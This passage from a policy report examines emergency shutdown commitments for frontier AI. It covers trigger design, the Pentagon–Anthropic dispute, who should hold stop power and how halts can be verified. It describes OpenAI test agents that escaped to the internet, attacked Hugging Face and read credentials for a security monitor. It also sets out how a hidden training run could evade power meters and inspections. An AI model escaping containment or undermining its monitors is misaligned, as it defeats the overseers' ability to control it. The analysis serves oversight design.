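| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. If each period is a day, the authority would face a real emergency about every three years and a false alarm about every 100 days.

Catching every emergency would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because the 999 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it much more, to about half. The share would also be about half if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% but emergencies were ten times as common. How likely an alarm is to be real therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the models are, which people disagree about.

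An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a cheap response. The authority would act about 11.5 times for every real emergency it caught. If pausing one group of tests costs $1 million, the pauses would cost $11.5 million per real emergency, which is well worth it if the pause prevents a serious attack. If withdrawing a model from all its customers costs $1 billion, the withdrawals would cost $11.5 billion per real emergency, and some of the harm to hospitals or network defenders may be irreversible.

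A second check is therefore very valuable before a drastic step. Suppose a different team runs an independent test with the same accuracy on each of the 1,094 alarms. It confirms about 90 of the real emergencies and only 10 of the false alarms, so about 90% of confirmed alarms are real. But the two tests together miss about 10 emergencies in 100, compared with five for the first test alone.

The second check has to be independent of the first. If both teams rely on the same faulty logs, and the second confirms a fifth of the false alarms, only about 31% of confirmed alarms are real. In June, officials could have asked a laboratory unconnected with Amazon or Anthropic to repeat the experiment, using the weaker models for comparison.

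A handover commitment could apply this reasoning in stages. A single alarm might require the developer to save its logs, cut the affected system off from the internet and pause the test. A confirmed alarm could lead the developer to order a company-wide halt or withdraw a public model. Gruetzemacher goes further for Class 2 measures, requiring extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level.

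### The case against waiting

A second check takes time that an authority may not have. At Hugging Face, a careful check that took a day would have come too late.

Strong evidence may also never arrive. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers cannot responsibly create realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour, and that people may be unable to detect or recover from the worst incidents. They conclude that weak evidence does not justify inaction, but they recommend sustained investment in better testing and warn against both "short-term alarm" and dismissal. Their argument does not go as far as supporting a shutdown on a single ambiguous signal.

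Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) also emphasises reversibility, explaining that the warning level moves from 3 to 4 when people may be losing the ability to change course.

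These are good reasons to act quickly, but mostly with steps that are easy to reverse. If a model starts copying its weights to an outside server, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Cutting the data centre's outside connection might stop the copying, and staff could restore the connection within hours if the alarm proved false, so the authority should not wait for a second opinion before cutting it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts also makes stopping the default. Gruetzemacher recommends the same default for equipment, so that a broken circuit breaker disconnects the system instead of letting it run.

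The argument about irreversible harm is dangerous without a limit, because someone who multiplies even a tiny probability by the harm of human extinction can justify any order, however often earlier warnings have been wrong. A commitment should therefore require some specific evidence about the model in question, not only a catastrophic scenario.

### The triggers applied to June and July 2026

The table applies the example triggers to both events. The July dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

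| Trigger | June: Claude Fable 5 | July: Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | No. Nobody identified a victim. | Probably not. No public estimate comes near this level. |
| Capability: exploits unknown flaws without help | Probably, before the release on 9 June, on Anthropic's tests. | Yes in principle, from about 26 June, when agents took over an internal service. Only OpenAI had the evidence, and it did not grasp it at the time. |
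| Conduct: resists an order to stop | No. People bypassed the safeguards. | No known case. A wider rule against evading controls could have fired in late May, on OpenAI's information. |
| Safeguard failure: a serious jailbreak or an escape from an offline test | Disputed. Amazon's report reached officials on 11 June. | Yes, in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet. |
| Developer's request | No. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. | Not before 19 July, and perhaps never, because OpenAI stopped the tests itself. |
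| Declaration by an authority | Yes, on 12 June, on Amazon's report and the government's own tests. | Hardly before 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. |

The harm trigger would probably have missed both events. A lower threshold, such as any break-in at another company, would have covered the July attack from 11 July onward, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was fighting.

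Only the safeguard trigger and the wider conduct rule would clearly have given OpenAI or an authority weeks to prevent that attack. They would also have been triggered by many harmless lapses, and an engineer who saw one agent reach the internet in May might reasonably have fixed the fault and carried on. Grouping related incidents would have helped, because the May observation, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July all involved agents misusing the same internal service. If a rule had required OpenAI to keep records after the first incident, pause the tests after the second and bring in an outside reviewer after the third, the tests might not have resumed on 7 July. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but a rule that counts incidents doesn't depend on anyone noticing it.

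In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, Amazon's report could have justified a quick temporary restriction on security work under the staged approach while another laboratory repeated the tests. It was weak grounds for withdrawing two models within hours. The government's reasons were also unclear. Fortune (2026) mentions a reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos, which Anthropic said the White House had never raised with it. Whoever declares an emergency should have to name the trigger, so that a second team knows what to check.

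### How developers and others could game a trigger

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a capability trigger is not to measure the capability properly. It could skip a test, postpone it until after a launch or give the model too little time to succeed. A commitment can remove the advantage of skipping or delaying a test by treating the model as having crossed the threshold if the test is missing or late. It could also presume that a new model has crossed the threshold if a generally weaker model from the same company already has.

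A developer can also choose test conditions that make its model look safer. After the July attack, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A company could report that result while its researchers kept using the riskier setup. The trigger should therefore apply to every setup in which the company runs the model, including its internal tests.

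Monitoring can have unintended gaps. OpenAI had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. A trigger that relied on those monitors would not have fired. OpenAI now requires them for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitored system may also interfere with the monitoring. Axios reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

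Developers have an incentive to grade incidents leniently because they have the most to lose, and they also hold most of the evidence. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, developers score jailbreak reports by their own opaque rules, and outsiders often have no way to submit one. It would help to publish the rules and to let the person who found a jailbreak appeal the score to an independent assessor, although developers would reasonably want the technique kept secret during the appeal.

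Outsiders who report a problem may have their own motives. The June order followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to the treasury secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a financial reason not to exaggerate, but another company might want a rival's best model taken off the market. An authority should accept outsiders' reports, since the developer may not volunteer the information, but it should reproduce the result before taking any step that would give a rival an advantage.

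On the jailbreak scale, a jailbreak scores lower once other widely available models can do the same thing, so a developer could lower the scores of jailbreaks of its best model by releasing a cheaper one with similar hacking skills. Scores could also fall as rival developers all released more dangerous models. Assessors could guard against this by also comparing each jailbreak with a set of older tools, which they would update only when defenders have had time to catch up.

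## Choosing who receives control, and limiting what they can do

A government that can switch off an AI model might use that power to punish a company it dislikes or make demands unrelated to safety. This is the most serious objection to a handover commitment, and the risk is real. In early 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models without restrictions.

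### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction in its terms and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address what AI makes possible in mass surveillance. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

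On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

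Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

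The government mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also doubted that the military could rely on Claude in combat. He wrote that the company could alter the model's safeguards and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either restriction. Commanders would probably struggle to plan operations under that arrangement. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly stresses the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful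 military uses.

Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it, and that it had not objected to the operation. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer also told an appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied a law about sabotage too broadly. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth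 had announced the ban. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the memo's central claim, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation,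 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at restrictions that a supplier openly writes into a contract. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the majority's reading could make the law a means of coercing contractors.

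Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026)).

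The Pentagon never tried to switch Claude off for the public, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about shutdown powers, but it is still a warning to anyone drafting them. Henderson reads the procurement law as written to guard against hostile actors, but officials used it against an American company in a contract dispute. If the September ruling survives, drafters should expect courts to read a broad trigger broadly, regardless of the danger Congress had in mind.

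### Whether companies are any safer

Leaving control with the companies also has dangers. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their tests in June 2026 but didn't, and all three leading developers have weakened their promises to halt. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive. A company could also secretly misuse a powerful model, and outsiders might find that harder to discover than misuse by a government department, which at least answers to courts and Congress.

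If a handover commitment gives an outside authority only the power to stop a model, the company keeps its own veto and the authority gains one. The company can still refuse to let the military use its model for surveillance, and the authority can refuse to let the company run a dangerous model. Neither can make the model do something over the other's objection. This is safer than giving either of them complete control, as long as officials cannot use a halt to bargain for something else.

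### Unofficial power and unpredictable approvals

Officials can already bargain in this way. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that since June the government has in practice decided which models companies may release, when, and to whom, without a statute or public rules. The left-leaning think tank imagines officials secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Officials could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

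These examples are hypothetical, and the White House says companies need no permission. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress grant a temporary version of the power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. That seems right, because officials will have informal power over developers whether or not anyone signs a handover commitment.

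Dean Ball, a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, made a different complaint that month in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He thought the security concerns were serious but wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Officials would therefore always say no until they had a standard. Delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

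The forecast was too pessimistic, since officials allowed the public release of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks. But they didn't publish a standard, so the next developer still had to guess what officials would require.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them or what they would shut off. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, doesn't define "shut down". The objection about who would use the switch is weaker, since both bills in Congress name a cabinet secretary, though neither explains why that person is the right choice.

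### Five possible receiving authorities

| Candidate | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet department | Hours | Mostly borrowed from other agencies | Low | Answers to the president and Congress |
| CAISI | Days, if it tests the model first | High for a government body | Low | Weak until Congress gives it powers |
| Industry-funded body | Slow if a developer objects | Potentially the highest | High from the president, doubtful from industry | Depends on a statute and a public supervisor |
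| Court | Days at best, often months | Low | High | High |
| International body | Unknown | None yet | High from any one government | Best for users abroad, contested in Washington |

Of the candidates, only a cabinet department has shown it can act fast enough. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours. Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the choice of department matters less than it once did, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Moving the power to an agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission would therefore do little to protect it from politics. Thomas considers Commerce too friendly to industry, but finds that Energy has no culture of regulation and Treasury lacks technical knowledge.

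CAISI knows more about frontier models than most of the government does, but it can't resist the officials above it. Ball recounts that those officials hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. For much of the crisis that followed after Mythos appeared, CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order and could not talk to other agencies. CAISI could provide the evidence for an emergency order, but it would need legal protection before anyone could rely on it to contradict a cabinet secretary.

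The industry-funded option copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Google proposed an AI version in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped draft a plan for such a body.

Thomas offers the most detailed design, in which any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join a rule-making body. Only a handful of models now reach that threshold. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove a governor, so a president could not fire one. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, which could pay engineers about $1 million a year. A government supervisor would have to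 approve the body's rules and could write its own if the body failed to act.

This body would be poorly suited to receiving control in an emergency. A developer that disputed a finding would first enter settlement talks, and could then appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. Thomas would leave it to the supervisor to suspend released models. Thomas also sees developers' desire to have their rivals scrutinised as an advantage, but in an emergency it would create a conflict of interest, because a developer's rivals would profit if it were halted. The body would be more useful for inspecting companies beforehand and supplying experts during a crisis.

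A court is the most independent candidate, but it has little technical knowledge and is usually slow. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation, and decided the case 200 days after it began, even on an expedited schedule. Judges can move faster when a statute requires it, as with the 24-hour deadline for bank takeovers. But they are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing an order than to giving one.

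An international body would have the best claim to act for everyone affected. The June order cut off users around the world who cannot vote in American elections. The Cairo Review notes that OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested coordination modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China. But no such body exists, and governments are unlikely to let a new agency close their data centres, given that they would not let the WHO close their borders. Thomas favours Google's more modest idea that each country should test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Governments could extend this to emergencies by agreeing to enforce one another's temporary halts.

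So a cabinet secretary is probably the least bad choice for the first few days. The other candidates are more useful as checks on the secretary.

### What each limit would cost in speed

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* contains the clearest proposal for combining speed with review. A senior official in an office named by statute, advised by technical staff, could halt development, internal use or release. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did so, the order would stay in force, up to a fixed limit, while the court considered the case on an expedited schedule. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

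This review would not delay the initial halt. Under such a rule, the order against Anthropic, which arrived on a Friday evening, would have lapsed on Monday evening unless officials had taken their evidence to a judge. But the government might have to go to court before anyone understood the danger, and if the judge ran out of time, the developer could restart the model. In bank takeovers, by contrast, the government wins if the court misses its deadline. The ARI rule protects companies better, but Congress would have to make the time limit long enough for a judge to hear technical witnesses.

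A two-key rule, which requires two officials to agree, would guard against one person's bad judgement. It might delay action by minutes if both officials had deputies on call, or by a day if one could not be found. It offers little protection against a president who can fire both. ARI in effect makes a judge the second official, but only after the model has stopped, which seems a better use of the time. Requiring a second official's approval beforehand makes more sense for drastic steps such as taking custody.

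Giving written reasons takes very little effort. An official could give a one-page explanation with the order and a fuller one within a day, and send any classified evidence only to the judge. In the Pentagon case, the memo let Judge Lin test the claim about a back door, but in June Anthropic had no such document to respond to.

An expiry date also does not slow the first halt, but experience with public health emergencies suggests that it restrains officials only if someone else must approve renewals.

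If the government had to compensate developers for every halt, officials might wait too long to order one because of the expense. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon's designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, and a worldwide halt could cost more. But if the government never had to pay, officials would have no financial reason to avoid careless orders. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to pay only when a court finds that the order lacked substantial evidence, or that officials kept it in force after the developer had met the return condition.

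### Writing the return condition

A useful return condition specifies a test, who will run it, and when the authority must respond. For Fable 5, the order could have required the reported jailbreak to fail in at least 99% of attempts by a laboratory that neither side controlled, so Anthropic would have known what it had to build.

Officials may not know enough to write such a test on the first day. The initial order could identify only the danger, and the condition could follow within 72 hours, when the government goes to court. This would not delay stopping the model.

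Drafting the test is harder. If it covers only one technique, the developer can pass by blocking that technique and leaving similar ones open. If it requires the model to be "safe", it may be impossible to pass, since Anthropic doubts that any model can fully resist jailbreaks. There may be no reliable test for a model that deceives its developers. After a few months, the decision should pass to Congress or an ordinary regulator, so that an emergency authority doesn't keep renewing a short halt for years.

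It should also be easier to lift an order than to impose one, but the June order was harder to lift. A better rule would let one official end a halt once the independent tester reports success, and require two officials to continue it.

### Why custody is more dangerous than stop power

If an official misuses the power to stop a model, the public will know, because customers lose access and the company complains. A court can then order the model restored. The company loses money in the meantime, but the official cannot use the model for anything.

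These protections disappear if the authority holds the weights itself. The Pentagon, for example, had its own copies of Claude. According to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not change those copies, shut them down or see what the military asked them. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in a contract, and an authority that seized the weights would not have signed one. It could copy the model, train away its safeguards and use it for the surveillance that the developer had refused to support, and the developer might never find out.

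Some agencies could gain from keeping a model away from the public while using it themselves. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA also helped decide whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for its models to return.

A commitment should forbid the authority, and anyone it shares the weights with, from using the model while they hold it. The ban should cover military, intelligence and commercial work, with criminal penalties for officials who break it. It should also apply to the power to stop a model, so that an agency cannot keep its own access after withdrawing everyone else's, unless it needs that access to deal with the emergency. The ban would not slow a shutdown, but it could slow an investigation, because engineers may have to run the model to understand what went wrong. They could do that on the developer's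 isolated servers, watched by staff from the developer and the authority. Anything beyond agreed tests would need a judge's permission.

Custody may still be necessary if a developer cannot protect the weights from theft or refuses to stop. The weights should then go to a custodian that has no use for them, rather than to an intelligence agency. The custodian could hold them encrypted while a court and the developer each kept part of the key, so that no single party could run the model. This would take longer to arrange than a halt, so the authority should order the halt first.

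## Checking that a developer has complied

An authority that orders a developer to halt a model has to find out whether the company obeyed. That is hardest for internal tests and training runs, which outsiders normally cannot see. Some of the checking also has to happen before an emergency, because a company that has never practised a halt may be unable to carry one out. The authority needs to establish four things, and the company holds much of the evidence for each:

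| What the authority needs to know | What would show it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company can stop its systems | A timed drill without warning | The company, unless an outsider runs the drill |
| The company reports incidents fully and on time | Security alerts, agents' transcripts, staff messages | Mostly the company, though victims and cloud providers hold parts |
| The company has carried out an order | Power readings, lists of running jobs, inspections of servers | The company, its cloud providers and its electricity suppliers |
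| The activity has not resumed | The same readings over weeks, records of every copy of the weights | The same firms, and anyone else who has a copy |

### Drills before an emergency

A live drill is the best evidence that a company can stop its systems. In an unannounced drill, the staff on duty would have to find and stop copies of a harmless test model. This would be more convincing if an outside observer, helped by one or two managers, started 20 copies in different parts of the company's network. The observer would know where the copies were, so the company could not pass just by reporting that it had finished. Finding all 20 would still leave some doubt, because a company that misses 14% of copies on average would find them all about one time in 20.

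Drills also show whether people use the emergency controls they have. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An engineer may hesitate in the same way if they are unsure whether an alert is serious or who has the authority to stop an expensive test.

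Drills today are mostly voluntary. Z.ai reported holding one in 2025, and the British amendment on data centres would make regular exercises compulsory. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at each point where someone could halt it. Drills would be a natural way to enforce that duty. But a real halt could go much worse than a drill on a harmless model, because a harmless model does not hide or resist, and stopping it costs the company almost nothing.

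### Logs and incident reports

OpenAI took weeks or months to report some of its agents' break-ins. An authority has to know when staff first saw a problem to judge whether a report is late, and it could learn this from security alerts and internal messages. It also needs the agents' transcripts and records of their network activity to judge whether the report is complete.

Developers already keep logs, but a log contains only what somebody chose to record, and anyone with enough access can change it. AI agents have weakened some developers' own monitoring, so an authority should not rely on checks that the system under investigation can alter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's survey, suggests an uneditable database of all agent actions as a safeguard.

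Every few minutes, the developer could send an outside body a short digital fingerprint of its latest log entries, without sharing the entries themselves. Changing a single character in those entries would change the fingerprint, so an investigator could later detect tampering. Fingerprints cannot show that the log was true or complete when the developer made it, so records from victims and cloud providers are still useful.

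Investigators also need a right to see the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, METR outlined the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might require. That access currently depends on the company's consent. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators already have some of this access. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei gave them the jobs of verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether its models and training are aligned with human intentions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier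 in development.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

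OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

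| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams have | Its own findings, with no company veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
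| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected tests | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Findings as the work goes on | Confidential information |

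None of these arrangements lets an evaluator order a stop. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for an agency that can punish the bank. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

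OpenAI's terms allow less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will at least report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

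The publishing rules matter most when something goes wrong. Transluce's agreement would prevent it from publishing results about an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo says it may report that OpenAI has declined to confirm something (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what it was.

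The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic gave up more control over publication under the October terms, which let it require METR to remove only certain kinds of information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

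Even these terms allowed Anthropic to withhold a great deal. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. Its first report, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

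Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

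Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping the material from the public, but much less reason to keep it from an authority that can protect secrets. A handover commitment should therefore state that the receiving authority can read the full version. Under its agreement, Transluce's unredacted findings already go to the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so a similar arrangement with an outside body would not be a large step.

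The evaluators would also have to be present when an emergency began, but one of the pilots lasts only six weeks and another four months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate a concern. Quarterly reports would be too slow in an emergency, so evaluators would need permission to call the authority immediately, without first asking the company.

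### What an electricity meter can show

An inspector can check compliance with an order only if the order specifies what must stop. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she observes that developers do not make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. An order to stop is simpler than a claim that a model is safe. It can list the data centres, training runs and versions of the weights it covers.

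The authority also needs to know what a developer's normal operations look like. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies tell the public or their home government about a large training run before it begins, including when it will start and end, how much computing power it will use, and where the cluster is. They could also name the cluster's owner and main source of energy. Belfield points out that companies already have this information, so sharing it would take little extra work. Governments could keep the sensitive parts secret.

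Suppose an authority orders a one-gigawatt cluster to halt. Belfield thought in 2025 that a cluster this size would make economic sense only for training a frontier model. For simplicity, this example assumes the cluster uses Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Nvidia rates an eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Adding 10% for cooling and other losses gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the cluster has about 710,000 chips.

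Idle equipment still uses electricity. If it uses a quarter of its full-load power, the meter would show the cluster's power falling from 1,000 megawatts to 250 after the halt. Each chip returned to full load would add about 1.05 kilowatts.

A secret run could hide if its power use was smaller than the normal variation in the remaining 250 megawatts, for instance because the cooling works harder on a hot afternoon. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, gives an idea of what such a run could achieve. Meta reported that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 computing operations, on up to 16,384 H100s that each performed roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The number of hidden chips is the variation divided by 1.05 kilowatts, and the training time follows from that:

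| Variation that could hide a run | Share of the cluster's full power | Chips still working | Time to repeat Meta's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 0.1% | 950 | About 3 years |
| 10 megawatts | 1% | 9,500 | About 4 months |
| 50 megawatts | 5% | 48,000 | About 3 weeks |

A company that could hide 10 megawatts of power use could complete about a quarter of Meta's training during a 30-day halt, or about half with newer chips that do twice as much work for the same power. A company that only wanted to finish a nearly complete run, or add a little reinforcement learning, would need much less power. The figures for the idle share and the variation are assumptions, so an authority would have to measure both at the actual site before an emergency.

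A power meter works less well if the order covers only one of several training runs, because the company could move the freed chips to other work and total power use might hardly change. Power use also varies more while a cluster is busy. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when thousands of chips paused or restarted together. Averaging the readings over several hours would smooth out the fastest swings, but it would not show which model the chips were training.

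A company could also generate its own electricity, which a meter on the grid connection would not record. Belfield notes that satellite images can often reveal gas turbines at a data centre. Electricity meters and satellite images exist today, but using them to enforce a halt is only a proposal.

### Network records and inspections

Network records could fill some of the gaps. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and the equipment that connects them records how much. An authority would need access to that equipment, because most of the traffic stays inside the data centre and someone monitoring only the site's internet connection could miss an entire training run.

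On-site inspection is better at finding a run too small for the meter to detect. In the 10-megawatt example, the hidden run would occupy about 1,200 of the cluster's 89,000 servers. An inspector who checked 225 servers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that should have been idle. That assumes the company could not stop or move the run when the inspector arrived, so the inspector would need to get in quickly and freeze the list of running jobs first. The inspector could also disconnect servers and put seals on them, which would make a restart easier to notice.

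American law gives no authority a specific right to inspect an AI cluster after a stop order, though companies can let inspectors in voluntarily. Congress could create that right by passing a law with an audit clause, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Even then, inspectors could visit only the sites they know about, and they couldn't tell which model a server is running by looking at it.

### Why a single running copy is so hard to rule out

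Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in known places, but running one takes very few. Meta released a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B that fits on a single server with eight H100s. That server would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly 1/90,000 of the cluster's power. A meter at the site's entrance would not detect it, and the inspector checking 225 servers would have only about a one in 400 chance of finding it.

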